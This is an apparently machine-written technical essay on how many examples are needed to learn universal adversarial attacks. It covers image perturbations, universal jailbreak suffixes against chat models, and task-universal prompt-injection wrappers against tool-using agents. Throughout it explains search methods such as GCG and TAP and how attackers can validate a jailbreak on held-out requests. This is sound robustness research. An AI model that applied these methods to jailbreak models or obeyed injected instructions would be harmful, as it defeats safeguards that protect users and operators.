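# How many examples it takes to learn a universal attack, and what that means for robustness guarantees

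## Universal attacks and what it means to learn one

A universal attack on a machine-learning model is one fixed modification that makes the model fail on a large share of its inputs, including inputs the attacker never saw. The modification may be a faint pattern added to every image or a string of text appended to every request. In a per-input attack, the attacker works out a new modification for each input. Universal attacks take little effort to use because the attacker does nearly all the work beforehand, and they suit an attacker who cannot see the input in time to tailor a modification to it. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) gives the example of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which in effect adds the same pattern to every image.

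Building a universal attack is a learning problem. The attacker finds a modification that works on a limited set of examples and hopes it works on others. The defender likewise trains a model on a limited set of examples and hopes it withstands attacks on others. How many examples each needs is a question for learning theory. Most of the vocabulary comes from work on images.

### From images to agents

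Researchers already knew that a tiny change computed for one picture could flip a classifier's label for that picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) discovered that a single change could do the same for most natural pictures. Their algorithm starts with a blank perturbation and goes through a set of training images, skipping any whose label the current perturbation already changes. For each of the others, it computes the smallest extra change that takes the perturbed image to the classifier's decision boundary, adds that change to the perturbation, and brings the sum back within the permitted size. It repeats these passes until the perturbation changes the labels of a chosen share of the training images.

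The training set held 10,000 images, about ten for each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet collection, and no pixel value could change by more than 10 on a scale that runs to about 250. The resulting perturbation for a network named VGG-F changed the labels of 93.8% of the training images and 93.7% of 50,000 validation images not used to build it. For the deeper ResNet-152, the figures were 85.4% and 84.0%. Even 500 training images, fewer than one per class, were enough to produce a perturbation that changed the labels of more than 30% of the validation images for the network GoogLeNet. Fragility to noise cannot explain these results, because on another network, CaffeNet, a universal perturbation changed 85% of labels while random vectors of the same length changed 10%.

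These percentages are fooling rates. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) defines a fooling rate as the share of images whose label changes. A changed label is not always an error, since the perturbation may correct a mistake. For an accurate classifier, though, the number of changed labels is close to the number of errors.

In text, the modification is usually extra words. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) looks for short sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) that produce a chosen prediction when attached to any input from a dataset. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, such triggers cut accuracy on the entailment examples from 89.94% to 0.55%. The counterpart for chatbots is the universal jailbreak. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*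 (2025) gives the example of a suffix that produces a harmful answer when added to any harmful question the model would normally refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a suffix built on 25 harmful requests and tested on 100 others. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, it worked on 88% of those 25 requests and 84% of the other 100.

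Attackers can also target agents, meaning language models that call tools to read mail or move money. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read while working. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, distinguish two attackers. The single-task attacker knows exactly what the user has asked for and what the agent's environment contains. The task-universal attacker does not know the task, so it looks for a reusable wrapper, text placed before and after the malicious instruction, that works whatever the user has asked for.

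A universal attack need not use identical wording every time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) sorted successful entries to a public competition into groups of nearly identical strings, and the largest group, of 63 submissions, worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and across nine models. *Learning to Inject* (2026) goes further and uses reinforcement learning to train an attack policy, a rule for producing injections. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy succeeded 39.62% of the time, compared with 8.01% for the best baseline. Such a policy counts as universal if the attacker freezes it before meeting the tasks, even if the text it produces varies.

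### Fixed attacks against tailored ones

Let a task z be an input together with its correct outcome, let D be the distribution from which tasks come, and let V be the perturbation set, that is, the modifications open to the attacker. Write F(v, z) = 1 if modification v makes the model fail on task z, and 0 otherwise. The success of a fixed attack is then

A(v) = P[F(v, z) = 1] for z drawn at random from D,

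and the robust error of the model is

R = P[F(v, z) = 1 for at least one v in V].

A(v) is the attack success rate over the whole population of tasks. R is the success rate that a perfect per-input attacker would achieve by seeing z first and then picking whichever modification works.

The best universal attack can never succeed more often than the best per-input attacks. Whenever a fixed v causes failure on z, some allowed modification causes failure on z, so A(v) ≤ R for every v, including the best one. Equivalently, max E[F(v, z)] ≤ E[max F(v, z)], where both maxima run over v. Mummadi and colleagues prove the same inequality for general loss functions by noting that a per-input attacker can use the universal perturbation on every input. They add that ordinary error is a lower bound on both quantities if leaving the input unchanged is an allowed modification.

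A case with three equally likely inputs and two modifications shows the quantities coming apart.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modification v₁ | model fails | model fails | model correct | A(v₁) = 2/3 |
| Modification v₂ | model correct | model correct | model fails | A(v₂) = 1/3 |
| Whichever works, chosen per input | model fails | model fails | model fails | R = 1 |

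Every input is vulnerable, but no fixed attack works on more than two thirds of them. Something similar happens in a classifier that separates two equally common classes with a flat boundary. An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each input can push every point across the boundary, given a large enough budget. A fixed vector moves all points in the same direction, so it carries one class over the boundary and pushes the other further from it. It therefore fools at most half of the points, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) observe in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*.

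Low robust error therefore also protects against universal attacks, but a model that resists universal attacks can still have high robust error. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) calls it overly conservative to require per-input robustness when a realistic attacker can only mount a universal attack.

The inequality concerns the best attacks that exist, which a search may well miss. When Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, they succeeded on 56%, while their single shared suffix succeeded on 84% of held-out requests. An attacker could have reused the shared suffix on each request, so the separate searches evidently missed attacks that existed. Hofer and colleagues found nearly equal success rates on the small open model Qwen3-4B, with 44.6% for single-task attacks and 45.2% for universal ones.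 Both kinds of attack came from TAP, a method in which one language model proposes and revises injections against another. A measured per-input success rate is thus only a lower bound on robust error, apart from sampling noise.

### Training tasks and fresh tasks

An attacker cannot compute A(v) directly, because it is an average over a population. The attacker instead measures Â(v), the success rate on n training tasks. The attack generalization gap is Â(v) − A(v), and testing the finished attack on held-out tasks gives an estimate of it. In the table above, an attacker whose only training task is input 3 will choose v₂ and record a success rate of 100%. The true success rate of v₂ is one third, so the gap is two thirds.

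Small training sets systematically overstate the attacker's success. Mummadi and colleagues consider perturbations that a group of s inputs must share, and show that the expected damage of the best shared perturbation never rises as s doubles. With s = 1 it equals the per-input figure, so an attacker with a single training task is in effect measuring robust error. For any s, it is at least the universal figure. In the three-input example, the attacker's expected training success is 1 with one random task and 7/9 with two, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of tasks grows.

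*Semantic Router* (2025) studies single perturbations that steer models which take both images and text. With ten training images, its attack on the model LLaVA was nearly perfect on those images but, when confined to a frame around the picture, worked on only 10% of test images. With fifty training images, the test figure was 95%. The test set held only 20 images, so each one changes the result by five points. Success on the training tasks alone would not have shown this difference. This is a reason for caution about results such as those of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), which reports a universal suffix's success on the same 50 requests per dataset used to build it. *VisualJevBench* (2026) is better designed to test whether an attack generalizes. Its attacks on models that answer questions about images stay frozen after training, and on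 unseen images they succeeded 33.15% of the time on average, ranging from 20.63% for misleading text in the picture to 43.25% for distracting highlights.

The theory assumes that training tasks and fresh tasks are independent draws from one distribution, but experiments often depart from this. Hofer and colleagues trained universal attacks on 18 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. The pairs came from three user tasks and two goals in each of three domains, so they contain only nine distinct user tasks and six distinct goals, and carry less information than 18 independent draws would. They also held back a fourth domain, travel booking, and bounds that assume a single distribution don't apply to tests on it. Against GPT-5, universal TAP attacks kept their modest success rate on new combinations within the training domains but fell to 0% on travel.

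The defender's gap, called the robust generalization gap, is robust error on fresh data minus robust error on the training data. The subtraction is reversed from the attacker's gap because the defender wants a low number and the attacker wants a high one. In both cases, a large positive gap is a sign of overfitting.

### Error, confidence and VC dimension

In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) use the standard formulation of the defender's problem. The learner knows the perturbation set, receives m independent labelled examples from an unknown distribution, and must output a classifier, which is compared with the best classifier in a fixed class H. The error ε is the most by which the output's robust error may exceed that of the best classifier in H. The confidence 1 − δ is the minimum probability, over the random draw of the examples, that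 the learner stays within this margin. Sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which some learner can meet this requirement for every distribution. For example, if ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner must have at least a 99% chance of producing a classifier whose robust error is no more than five percentage points above that of the best in H.

In the realizable setting, the best robust error in H is zero, so some classifier in H achieves zero robust error or classifiers in H can get arbitrarily close to it. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the learner only has to come close to the best robust error in H. Agnostic learning usually takes more examples, because the learner must tell good classifiers from slightly better ones when all of them make mistakes.

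All of this applies to the attacker, with modifications in place of classifiers. The attacker wants to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a modification v whose A(v) is within ε of the best possible. The problem is realizable if some modification works on every task. The three-input example is agnostic, since the best attack there succeeds only two thirds of the time.

The required number also depends on how rich the class is, which is usually measured by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the rules "output 1 if x is at least t, otherwise 0", with one rule for each number t, shatter any single point because t can lie on either side of it. They cannot shatter two points, because no rule outputs 1 on the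 smaller and 0 on the larger. The class therefore has VC dimension 1, although it contains infinitely many rules.

A set of attacks has a VC dimension in the same sense, since each attack labels every task as a success or a failure. The two modifications in the table give opposite results on every input, so they shatter any one input. Shattering two inputs would require four different patterns, and two attacks can produce at most two, so the dimension is 1 here too.

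### Examples, queries and computing time

Sample complexity counts only examples, so an attack may need few training tasks but many trials on each. GCG, one of the methods that Hofer and colleagues adapted, searches for a string by swapping tokens, guided by the model's gradients. It ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or as many as 3.7 million evaluations over 18 training pairs. A universal GCG run took about 21.9 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and a universal TAP run with the same 18 pairs took about 2.4 hours.

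The number of queries, meaning inputs sent to the target model, matters most to an attacker who has no other access. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and gradients, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The survey by Chaubey and colleagues covers data-independent methods, which use access to the target network instead of images to construct universal perturbations.

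A defender can also need a lot of computing time even when few examples are enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri's basic learner uses few examples, but it trains a separate classifier on each subset of them and takes a vote. With 50 examples, that means 2⁵⁰ classifiers, more than a thousand trillion. They also give a faster version that samples the subsets at random.

What counts as one example, or training task, depends on the system being attacked. For an image classifier, it is an input. For a chatbot, it is a request, and for an agent, it is a job in a particular environment, usually paired with something the attacker wants done. If the attack is meant to work on models the attacker cannot inspect, each surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect and uses in place of the target, is also a training task. One attack can therefore have two sample sizes. Zou and colleagues optimized one of their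 suffixes over 25 requests and four models at once. The 25 requests are evidence about whether the suffix works for a new request, but only the four models, all from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, are evidence about whether it works against a new model.

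## Bounds on how many tasks an attacker needs

An attacker can rely on the measured success rate Â(v) only if it is close to the true rate A(v). Learning theory gives upper bounds on the number of tasks this takes. These bounds depend heavily on how many attacks the attacker has searched through, and the simplest case is no search.

### One attack, fixed in advance

Suppose an attacker copies a jailbreak string from a website and tries it on n independent requests. Each trial succeeds or fails, so Â(v) behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average strays far from its expected value:

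P(|Â(v) − A(v)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 185 tasks. Halving ε quadruples the number, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles it. The number does not depend on the size of the model, the length of the string or the number of pixels. The inequality also holds for any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of repeated runs in which an attack works, so it can be used for chatbots that answer differently each time.

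The same formula gives the margin of error for a success rate measured on a test set. Zou and colleagues measured 84% success on 100 held-out requests, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of plus or minus 13.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin is 0.6 points for the 50,000 validation images that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used, and 30 points for the 20 test images in *Semantic Router*.

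### The best of many attacks

Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly once the attacker uses the tasks to choose the attack. If an attacker tests 32,000 attacks that each work on half of all tasks, on average about 31 of them will succeed on all ten training tasks. An attacker who picks one of those will estimate its success rate at 100% when it is actually 50%.

The usual remedy is the union bound: the chance that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their chances. If each of N attacks has at most a 2 exp(−2nε²) chance of a misleading training score, the chance that any of them does is at most N times that. Solving as before gives

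n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

With this many tasks, all N measured rates are within ε of the true rates at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds however the attacker searched among the N attacks. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of N, so doubling the number of attacks adds only about 35 tasks when ε = 0.1.

N is still enormous for strings of text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) strings of 20 tokens. The natural logarithm of that number is 207.5, so the formula gives about 10,560 tasks.

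That figure is enough to measure every attack's rate to within ε, but the attack with the best training score may still be up to 2ε worse than the best attack in the set, because its own score can be too high by ε and the best attack's score too low by ε. To bring the shortfall down to ε, the attacker must measure each rate to within ε/2, which takes four times as many tasks, or about 42,000 here. This is the sample size 2 ln(2N/δ)/ε² in Princeton University's lecture notes *ERM, Finite Classes and the Uniform Convergence Property*.

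An attacker needs far fewer tasks if the attack succeeds on every training task. An attack is bad if it fails on more than a share ε of all tasks. A bad attack succeeds on n independent tasks with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). Summing this bound over N attacks and setting the total to δ gives n = ln(N/δ)/ε, with ε in the denominator instead of ε². For the 20-token string and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, about 2,100 tasks are enough. For a single string fixed in advance, 30 successes in a row are enough.

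Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, reach the same dependence on length by another route. They study ordinary prompts, meaning one string placed before every query in a task, and count a prompt as successful on a query if the model gives the desired answer a high enough probability. An attacker's prefix fits this description when the desired answer is a harmful one. For a prompt of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T, they prove that

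n = (√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ)))² / ε²

tasks are enough for its success on the tasks to match its success in the population to within ε. For the 20-token string that is about 176,000, some seventeen times the union-bound figure. The excess comes from the constants in their more general proof technique and tells us nothing about strings.

Their lower bound is more informative. For any n up to L ln T / (2 − ln ε), they construct a model and a distribution on which, with probability 1 − ε, some string of length L has a gap of at least 1 − ε. With 20 tokens and ε = 0.1, this covers every n up to 48. The construction for this case uses a population of about 480 equally likely tasks. There are fewer than 10⁶⁷ ways to pick 48 of them and about 10⁹⁰ strings, so each possible training set can have its own string. Yu and colleagues then build a transformer that has memorized these pairings,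 so that each string works on its own 48 tasks and no others. An attacker who finds the string for their training set will see 100% success in training and at most 10% afterwards.

In the worst case, the number of tasks must grow in proportion to the length of the string, and proportional growth is also enough, so Yu and colleagues call the bound tight. However, the constants 48 and 10,560 differ by a factor of more than 200, and they apply to gaps of different sizes.

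### Likely strings and unlikely ones

The union bound treats every string alike, so gibberish takes up as much of the permitted error δ as plain English does. The attacker can divide δ unequally instead. Before seeing any tasks, the attacker gives each string v a weight P(v), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows that string an error probability of δP(v). The number of tasks needed for string v becomes

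n = (ln(1/P(v)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

A language model assigns a probability to every string, so its probabilities are convenient to use as weights. If it gives each token of a fluent 20-token attack a probability of about one in twenty, the bound falls from 10,560 tasks to about 3,200.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, apply a refined version of this idea to useful prompts. They note that counting all possible prompts makes bounds vacuous on small samples, meaning that the guaranteed error rate exceeds 100%. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify comments as hate speech or not, and searched for the prompt with the best guarantee, weighting prompts by their probability given a short description of the task. The best prompt they found was "Is this hate speech?", which had a log-probability of −17.4. It erred on 13.1% of 160 examples, which let them guarantee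 an error rate below 46.8% at 90% confidence. Its error rate on test data was 11.2%. A much longer prompt, optimized only for accuracy, made fewer errors in training (8.7%), but its log-probability was −83.3 and its bound was vacuous. It erred on 14.1% of the test data, though the confidence intervals of the two test results overlap.

A guarantee of 46.8% is of little practical use, as Madras and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty on improbable text is more interesting for attackers. GCG's token swaps tend to produce strings that language models assign low probability, while TAP uses a language model to write its attacks. Hofer and colleagues found that universal TAP attacks generalized substantially better than universal GCG attacks, as the weighted bound would suggest. But the two methods differ in so many other ways that this result is weak evidence for the bound.

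### Perturbations with continuous values

A perturbation of an image can take infinitely many values, so N is infinite and the union bound fails. The standard fix is to cover the set of perturbations with a finite grid. If a perturbation has d coordinates, each between −r and r, a grid of roughly (r/η)ᵈ points is enough to put some grid point within η of any perturbation in every coordinate. We also replace success with a score between 0 and 1 that changes by at most Kη when each coordinate moves by at most η.

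With η = ε/(4K), rounding a perturbation to its nearest grid point shifts its training score by at most ε/4 and its true score by at most ε/4. The attacker can spend the remaining ε/2 on measuring the scores of the grid points themselves. Applying the union bound to the grid gives

n ≈ 2 [d ln(4Kr/ε) + ln(2/δ)] / ε².

The number of tasks needed grows like d/ε², ignoring constants and a logarithm. Dudley's entropy integral, which combines grids of ever finer spacing, usually removes the logarithm. *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021) uses this standard technique for a different problem, certifying that a dynamical system stays stable under attack. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 150,528. For ε = 0.1, this gives about 15 million tasks. The figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the true constant depends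 on K and r.

The grid argument needs a score that changes gradually, but success jumps from 0 to 1. A bound for success can instead use the VC dimension D of the set of attacks. Lecture notes from UMass give a bound of the form c (D ln(D/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε², where c is a constant. The bound grows roughly linearly with D because D shattered tasks admit 2ᴰ patterns of success and failure. Over those tasks the attacker is in effect choosing among 2ᴰ attacks, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to D.

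### Choosing among finished candidates

An attacker can avoid the large terms, ln N and d, by splitting the tasks in two. The attacker first builds 100 candidate attacks on a small training set, by whatever method, perhaps restarting the search from 100 random strings. The attacker then freezes them and measures each one on held-out tasks. From the point of view of the held-out tasks, there are only 100 attacks, all fixed in advance, so the union bound gives

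n = ln(200/δ) / (2ε²),

or 415 held-out tasks for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A thousand candidates would take 530. It does not matter whether the candidates came from 10⁹⁰ strings or from a continuous space with 150,528 dimensions.

This method produces a reliable attack with little effort, but its guarantee is narrower than the previous one. It covers the measured rates of the 100 candidates and ensures that the winner is within 2ε of the best of them. The candidates could all be weak, and the winner could be far worse than the best attack in the whole space. The guarantee is still enough for most attackers, because someone who needs a jailbreak that works 80% of the time doesn't need an undiscovered string that would work 95% of the time.

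The bound for 100 fixed attacks does not cover candidates that the attacker improves using the held-out results and then retests on the same tasks, because the new candidates are no longer independent of those tasks. Madras and colleagues discuss a related method for honest users, Prompt Risk Control, which uses a validation set to bound a prompt's average loss or its loss in the worst few percent of cases. An attacker could use it in the same way.

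### Why the bounds are not predictions

Each of these sample sizes is sufficient to make the gap small with high probability. With fewer tasks, an attacker has no such guarantee, but the gap may still be small. For 25 tasks and 20-token strings, the union bound is more than 200 percentage points, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 100. Zou and colleagues trained a suffix on 25 requests and saw a gap of four points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images rather than 15 million, and their gap on VGG-F was 0.1 points.

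The bound is loose in large part because it covers every attack in the set at once, for any model and any distribution. The union bound adds up the error probabilities of near-identical attacks as if their errors never occurred together, but in practice these attacks succeed and fail on nearly the same tasks. A search also returns only one attack, which is seldom one of the contrived strings in Yu and colleagues' construction.

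For a linear classifier, the number of pixels is a poor guide to how many tasks an attacker needs. Such a classifier labels an image x by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Adding a perturbation v shifts this score by w·v for every image, so the attack's effect depends only on that one number. As w·v rises from its lowest value to its highest, each task switches between failure and success at most once. Two tasks can therefore show at most three of the four patterns of success and failure, which is too few to shatter them. The VC dimension of the set of attacks is therefore 1, even with 150,528 pixel values to adjust. Bounds based on intrinsic dimension use a similar effect for deep networks, which are not linear.

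A weak attack can also have no gap, as when it works on 5% of training tasks and 5% of fresh ones. With 42,000 tasks, the string with the best training score is guaranteed to be nearly the best of the 10⁹⁰ possible strings, but the attacker still has to find it. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prompt of limited length can reach a given loss on a given transformer is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP.

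The bounds are too optimistic if the task distribution changes, as it did when Hofer and colleagues applied their attacks to travel booking. Training on more tasks from the old distribution, however many, can't correct for the change.

### A bound for sets of perturbations

The bounds so far depend on the set of attacks only through a count of strings, grid points or patterns. Rademacher complexity measures more directly how easily a set of attacks can fit noise. To define it, we toss a fair coin for each of the n training tasks and find the attack whose successes and failures best match the tosses. We score the match from 0, if half the tosses agree, to 1, if they all do. The Rademacher complexity, Rad, is the average of this best score over many rounds of tosses. It is 0 if there is only one attack and 1 if the attacks shatter the training tasks.

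The classical theorem, which *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) states for classifiers, becomes a statement about attacks once modifications take the place of classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every attack v satisfies

A(v) ≥ Â(v) − Rad − 3 √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

*A Theoretically Grounded Extension of Universal Attacks from the Attacker's Viewpoint* (Patracone, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound that has the classical form but uses the Rademacher complexity of the set of perturbations instead of the set of models. The model under attack stays fixed, so its millions of weights do not count as parameters the attacker has learned. The paper also extends the bound to attacks that transfer between models.

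Their attack learns several perturbations together and uses whichever works best on each input, so it is not strictly universal. An earlier version of the work, *Semi-Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, called such attacks semi-universal because they fall between universal and per-input attacks. A set of perturbations can succeed on more inputs than any one of its members, but to benefit from this, an attacker must see the input before choosing or have several tries. A camera sticker allows neither, but someone typing into a chatbot can usually try again.

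This flexibility also raises the number of tasks the theory requires. With N possible attacks there are at most Nᵏ sets of k attacks, so ln N in the union bound becomes k ln N. For a set of five 20-token strings, the requirement rises from 10,560 tasks to about 52,000. Patracone and colleagues also prove that their training algorithm converges if the functions involved are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. This result applies to the optimization and doesn't guarantee performance on new images.

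Rademacher bounds for attackers also appear in applied work. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) derives one for a printed patch that misleads a car's object detector, and concludes that the patch is not overly prone to overfitting. The bound cannot rule out overfitting at a given sample size if its value there exceeds the largest possible gap between the patch's performance on training images and on new ones.

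### A bound through stability

In *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the algorithm that produces the attack rather than the size of the attack set. They ask how much the finished perturbation depends on any one training image. They measure the gap in loss, a number that rises as the model's answers get worse, and average it over random training sets.

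To measure the stability of an algorithm that builds a perturbation from n images, Jin and colleagues replace one image with a fresh one and run the algorithm again. They define stability as the distance between the old and new perturbations, averaged over the choice of image, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input, so lower values are better. They prove that when the attacker has the target model itself, the expected gap is no larger than the expected stability. The second run doesn't use the removed image, so that image is a fresh task for the second perturbation. If the two perturbations are nearly the same, the losses on a seen image and an unseen one are also nearly the same.

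A perturbed pixel must stay between black and white, so the permitted changes differ from image to image. Common algorithms clip the perturbation to fit whichever image they are processing. Jin and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm converges, its result satisfies the limits of every training image. A pixel that is pure black in one image and pure white in another then cannot change at all. Such an algorithm may be very stable simply because so few perturbations satisfy all the limits. Jin and colleagues instead clip to the average of the images' limits and add random noise at each step of the search.

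They derive an explicit bound on this algorithm's stability, which holds if the loss and its gradient change at limited rates and the training set is large enough to estimate the averages of those limits. As the search goes on, the bound first falls exponentially, then rises with the square root of the number of steps until it levels off at a constant.

That constant is too large to be informative. If no value in a perturbation exceeds r in size, two perturbations with d values are at most 2r√d apart, whatever the algorithm does. The bound levels off at more than twice the stability that this distance implies, so it can be useful only earlier in the search, if at all. It also doesn't give the number of tasks an attacker needs. A bound proportional to 1/n would, but here a larger n slows the initial fall, and the proof works only for a limited range of n.

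Jin and colleagues also consider an attacker who has only a surrogate model with the same architecture as the target. They state that the gap is then at least as large as before, and larger by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between surrogate and target. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another, and here the distributions are those of the two models' trained weights. Read literally, the statement cannot hold in general. Suppose training ends in one of two very different networks with equal chance, independently for the attacker and the target. The two distributions are identical and the distance between them is zero, so the gap should not grow, yet half the time the attacker has tuned the perturbation to the wrong network.

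The upper limit holds if one instead uses the average distance between the actual surrogate and the actual target. The claim that a surrogate never narrows the gap needs a further assumption, because a target that is easier to fool than the surrogate can make up for some of the loss on fresh images. The distance term can be reduced by using a surrogate closer to the target or, in bounds that count surrogate models as training tasks, by using more surrogates, but not by adding training images.

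## Why a few dozen examples can be enough

The grid bound requires about 15 million images because it covers every possible perturbation. An attacker needs far fewer if the model is weak in nearly the same direction for most inputs. The attacker can then compute per-input attacks for a few images, find the direction they have in common, and apply it to other images. The number of examples needed to estimate that direction depends on how much the per-input directions vary, and hardly at all on how many perturbations exist.

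In the extreme case of a linear classifier with two classes, a single image is enough to find the attack direction. The boundary is flat, so the shortest way across it is perpendicular to it from any starting image. A neural network's boundary is curved, so the shortest direction across it varies from image to image, but the hypothesis is that these directions are still mostly mixtures of a few common components.

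### Averaging the attack directions

In *Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples*, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020) turned this hypothesis into an algorithm and two theorems. Let A(x) be the perturbation that some per-input attack produces for image x, and let u(x) be A(x) divided by its length, which keeps only the direction. The algorithm computes u(x) for n images, stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix, and returns the matrix's top singular vector, v. This is the direction that best fits the rows, meaning that it maximizes the average squared cosine of its angle with them. The attacker scales v to the permitted size and adds it to every image.

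The algorithm works with any per-input attack. Kamath and colleagues tried the gradient of the model's loss, the sign of that gradient (a method called FGSM), and DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary.

For the whole population of images, the corresponding matrix is

M = E[u(x) u(x)ᵀ],

which has d rows and d columns for images with d values. For any direction v of length 1, the number vᵀMv is the average squared cosine between v and the attack directions. Its largest possible value is the top eigenvalue λ, and the direction that attains it is the top eigenvector. If all attack directions lie along one line, λ = 1. If they point evenly in all directions, λ = 1/d. The eigenvalues of M always add up to 1, and the intrinsic dimension r is this sum divided by the largest eigenvalue, so r = 1/λ. It is roughly the number of equally important components among the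 attack directions.

Kamath and colleagues plot the singular values for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, as evidence that a few components dominate. The values fall quickly for all three attacks, and the pattern is similar with 500 images and with 10,000. However, the values can fall quickly even when λ is well below 1.

### How many images it takes to find the direction

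Kamath and colleagues prove that a sample of order

n = r log(d) / ε²

is enough to recover the top eigenvector approximately. Here ε is the relative error in the estimated matrix, not an error in a success rate. The result holds with constant probability, and an extra term of order log(1/δ) raises the probability to 1 − δ.

The proof begins with covariance estimation. The attacker's sample matrix M̃ is an average of n independent matrices u(x)u(x)ᵀ, each with expected value M. A standard inequality for such averages bounds the expected difference between M̃ and M, measured in the direction where they differ most, by a constant times

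λ (√(r log(d)/n) + r log(d)/n).

With n as above, this is of order ελ. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, so the bound on the expected difference implies a bound on the difference itself that holds with constant probability.

It remains to show that similar matrices have similar top eigenvectors. This can fail when the top two eigenvalues are nearly equal, because a slight change to the matrix can then alter which eigenvector ranks first. The Davis–Kahan theorem rules this out when the top eigenvalue exceeds the second by a clear margin. If the margin is γλ, with γ greater than ε, the attacker's estimated vector lies within about ε/γ of either the true vector v or its opposite, −v, and the theorem doesn't determine which. The exact bound has an extra factor of 2√2, which a larger sample can offset.

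Suppose λ = 0.2, so r = 5. An average squared cosine of 0.2 is about 30,000 times the value for evenly spread directions in 150,528 dimensions, even though it corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees between a typical attack direction and v. The natural logarithm of 150,528 is 11.9, so r log(d) is about 60. If we take the unspecified constant as 1, an attacker who wants ε = 0.1 needs about 6,000 images. If the second eigenvalue is 0.1, then γ = 0.5 and the estimated vector is within 0.2 of the true one, an angle of about 11 degrees. Doubling the width and height of the images would quadruple the grid bound but increase the 6,000 images needed here by only about 12%.

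Six thousand images is still far more than a few dozen. With 64 images, the same formula gives ε ≈ 0.97. The theorem requires ε to be smaller than γ, so it applies only if γ is above about 0.97, and γ cannot exceed 1. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their bound requires more images than they needed in their experiments.

The attacker needs the gap only to recover one particular vector. If the top two eigenvalues tie, any mixture of the two tied directions fits the attacks equally well. With or without a gap, the estimated vector has an average squared cosine of at least (1 − 2ε)λ with the attack directions, because M̃ and M differ by at most ελ in every direction.

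### From a shared direction to a successful attack

A companion theorem connects λ to the fooling rate. Let P be the success rate of the per-input attack, b the length of its longest perturbation, and c a number between 0 and 1. The theorem concerns a step of length b/c along v, forwards or backwards. This step changes the model's label on at least a share

P − (1 − λ)/(1 − c²)

of inputs. To prove it, Kamath and colleagues first count the inputs whose attack direction has a cosine of at least c with v, ignoring its sign. The squared cosines average λ, and they are at most 1 for these inputs and less than c² for the rest, so these inputs make up at least (λ − c²)/(1 − c²) of the population. For each of them, a step of b/c along v goes at least as far in the direction of A(x) as A(x) itself does.

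The guarantee is weak unless λ is close to 1. With λ = 0.2, the theorem subtracts at least 80 percentage points from P, so it guarantees nothing for a per-input attack that succeeds less than 80% of the time. Even if P = 100%, choosing c² = 0.1 gives a guaranteed rate of only 11%, for a step more than three times as long as the longest per-input perturbation. With P still at 100%, λ = 0.9 and c² = 0.25 give a guaranteed rate of 87%, for a step twice as long as that perturbation.

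The theorem covers a semi-universal attack made of two opposite perturbations, rather than a single fixed one. The proof ignores the sign of the cosine, so the successful step may be forwards for one input and backwards for another. In the revised version of October 2022, Kamath and colleagues add the condition c < √λ, which keeps the subtracted term below 1, but the direction of the step can still differ between inputs.

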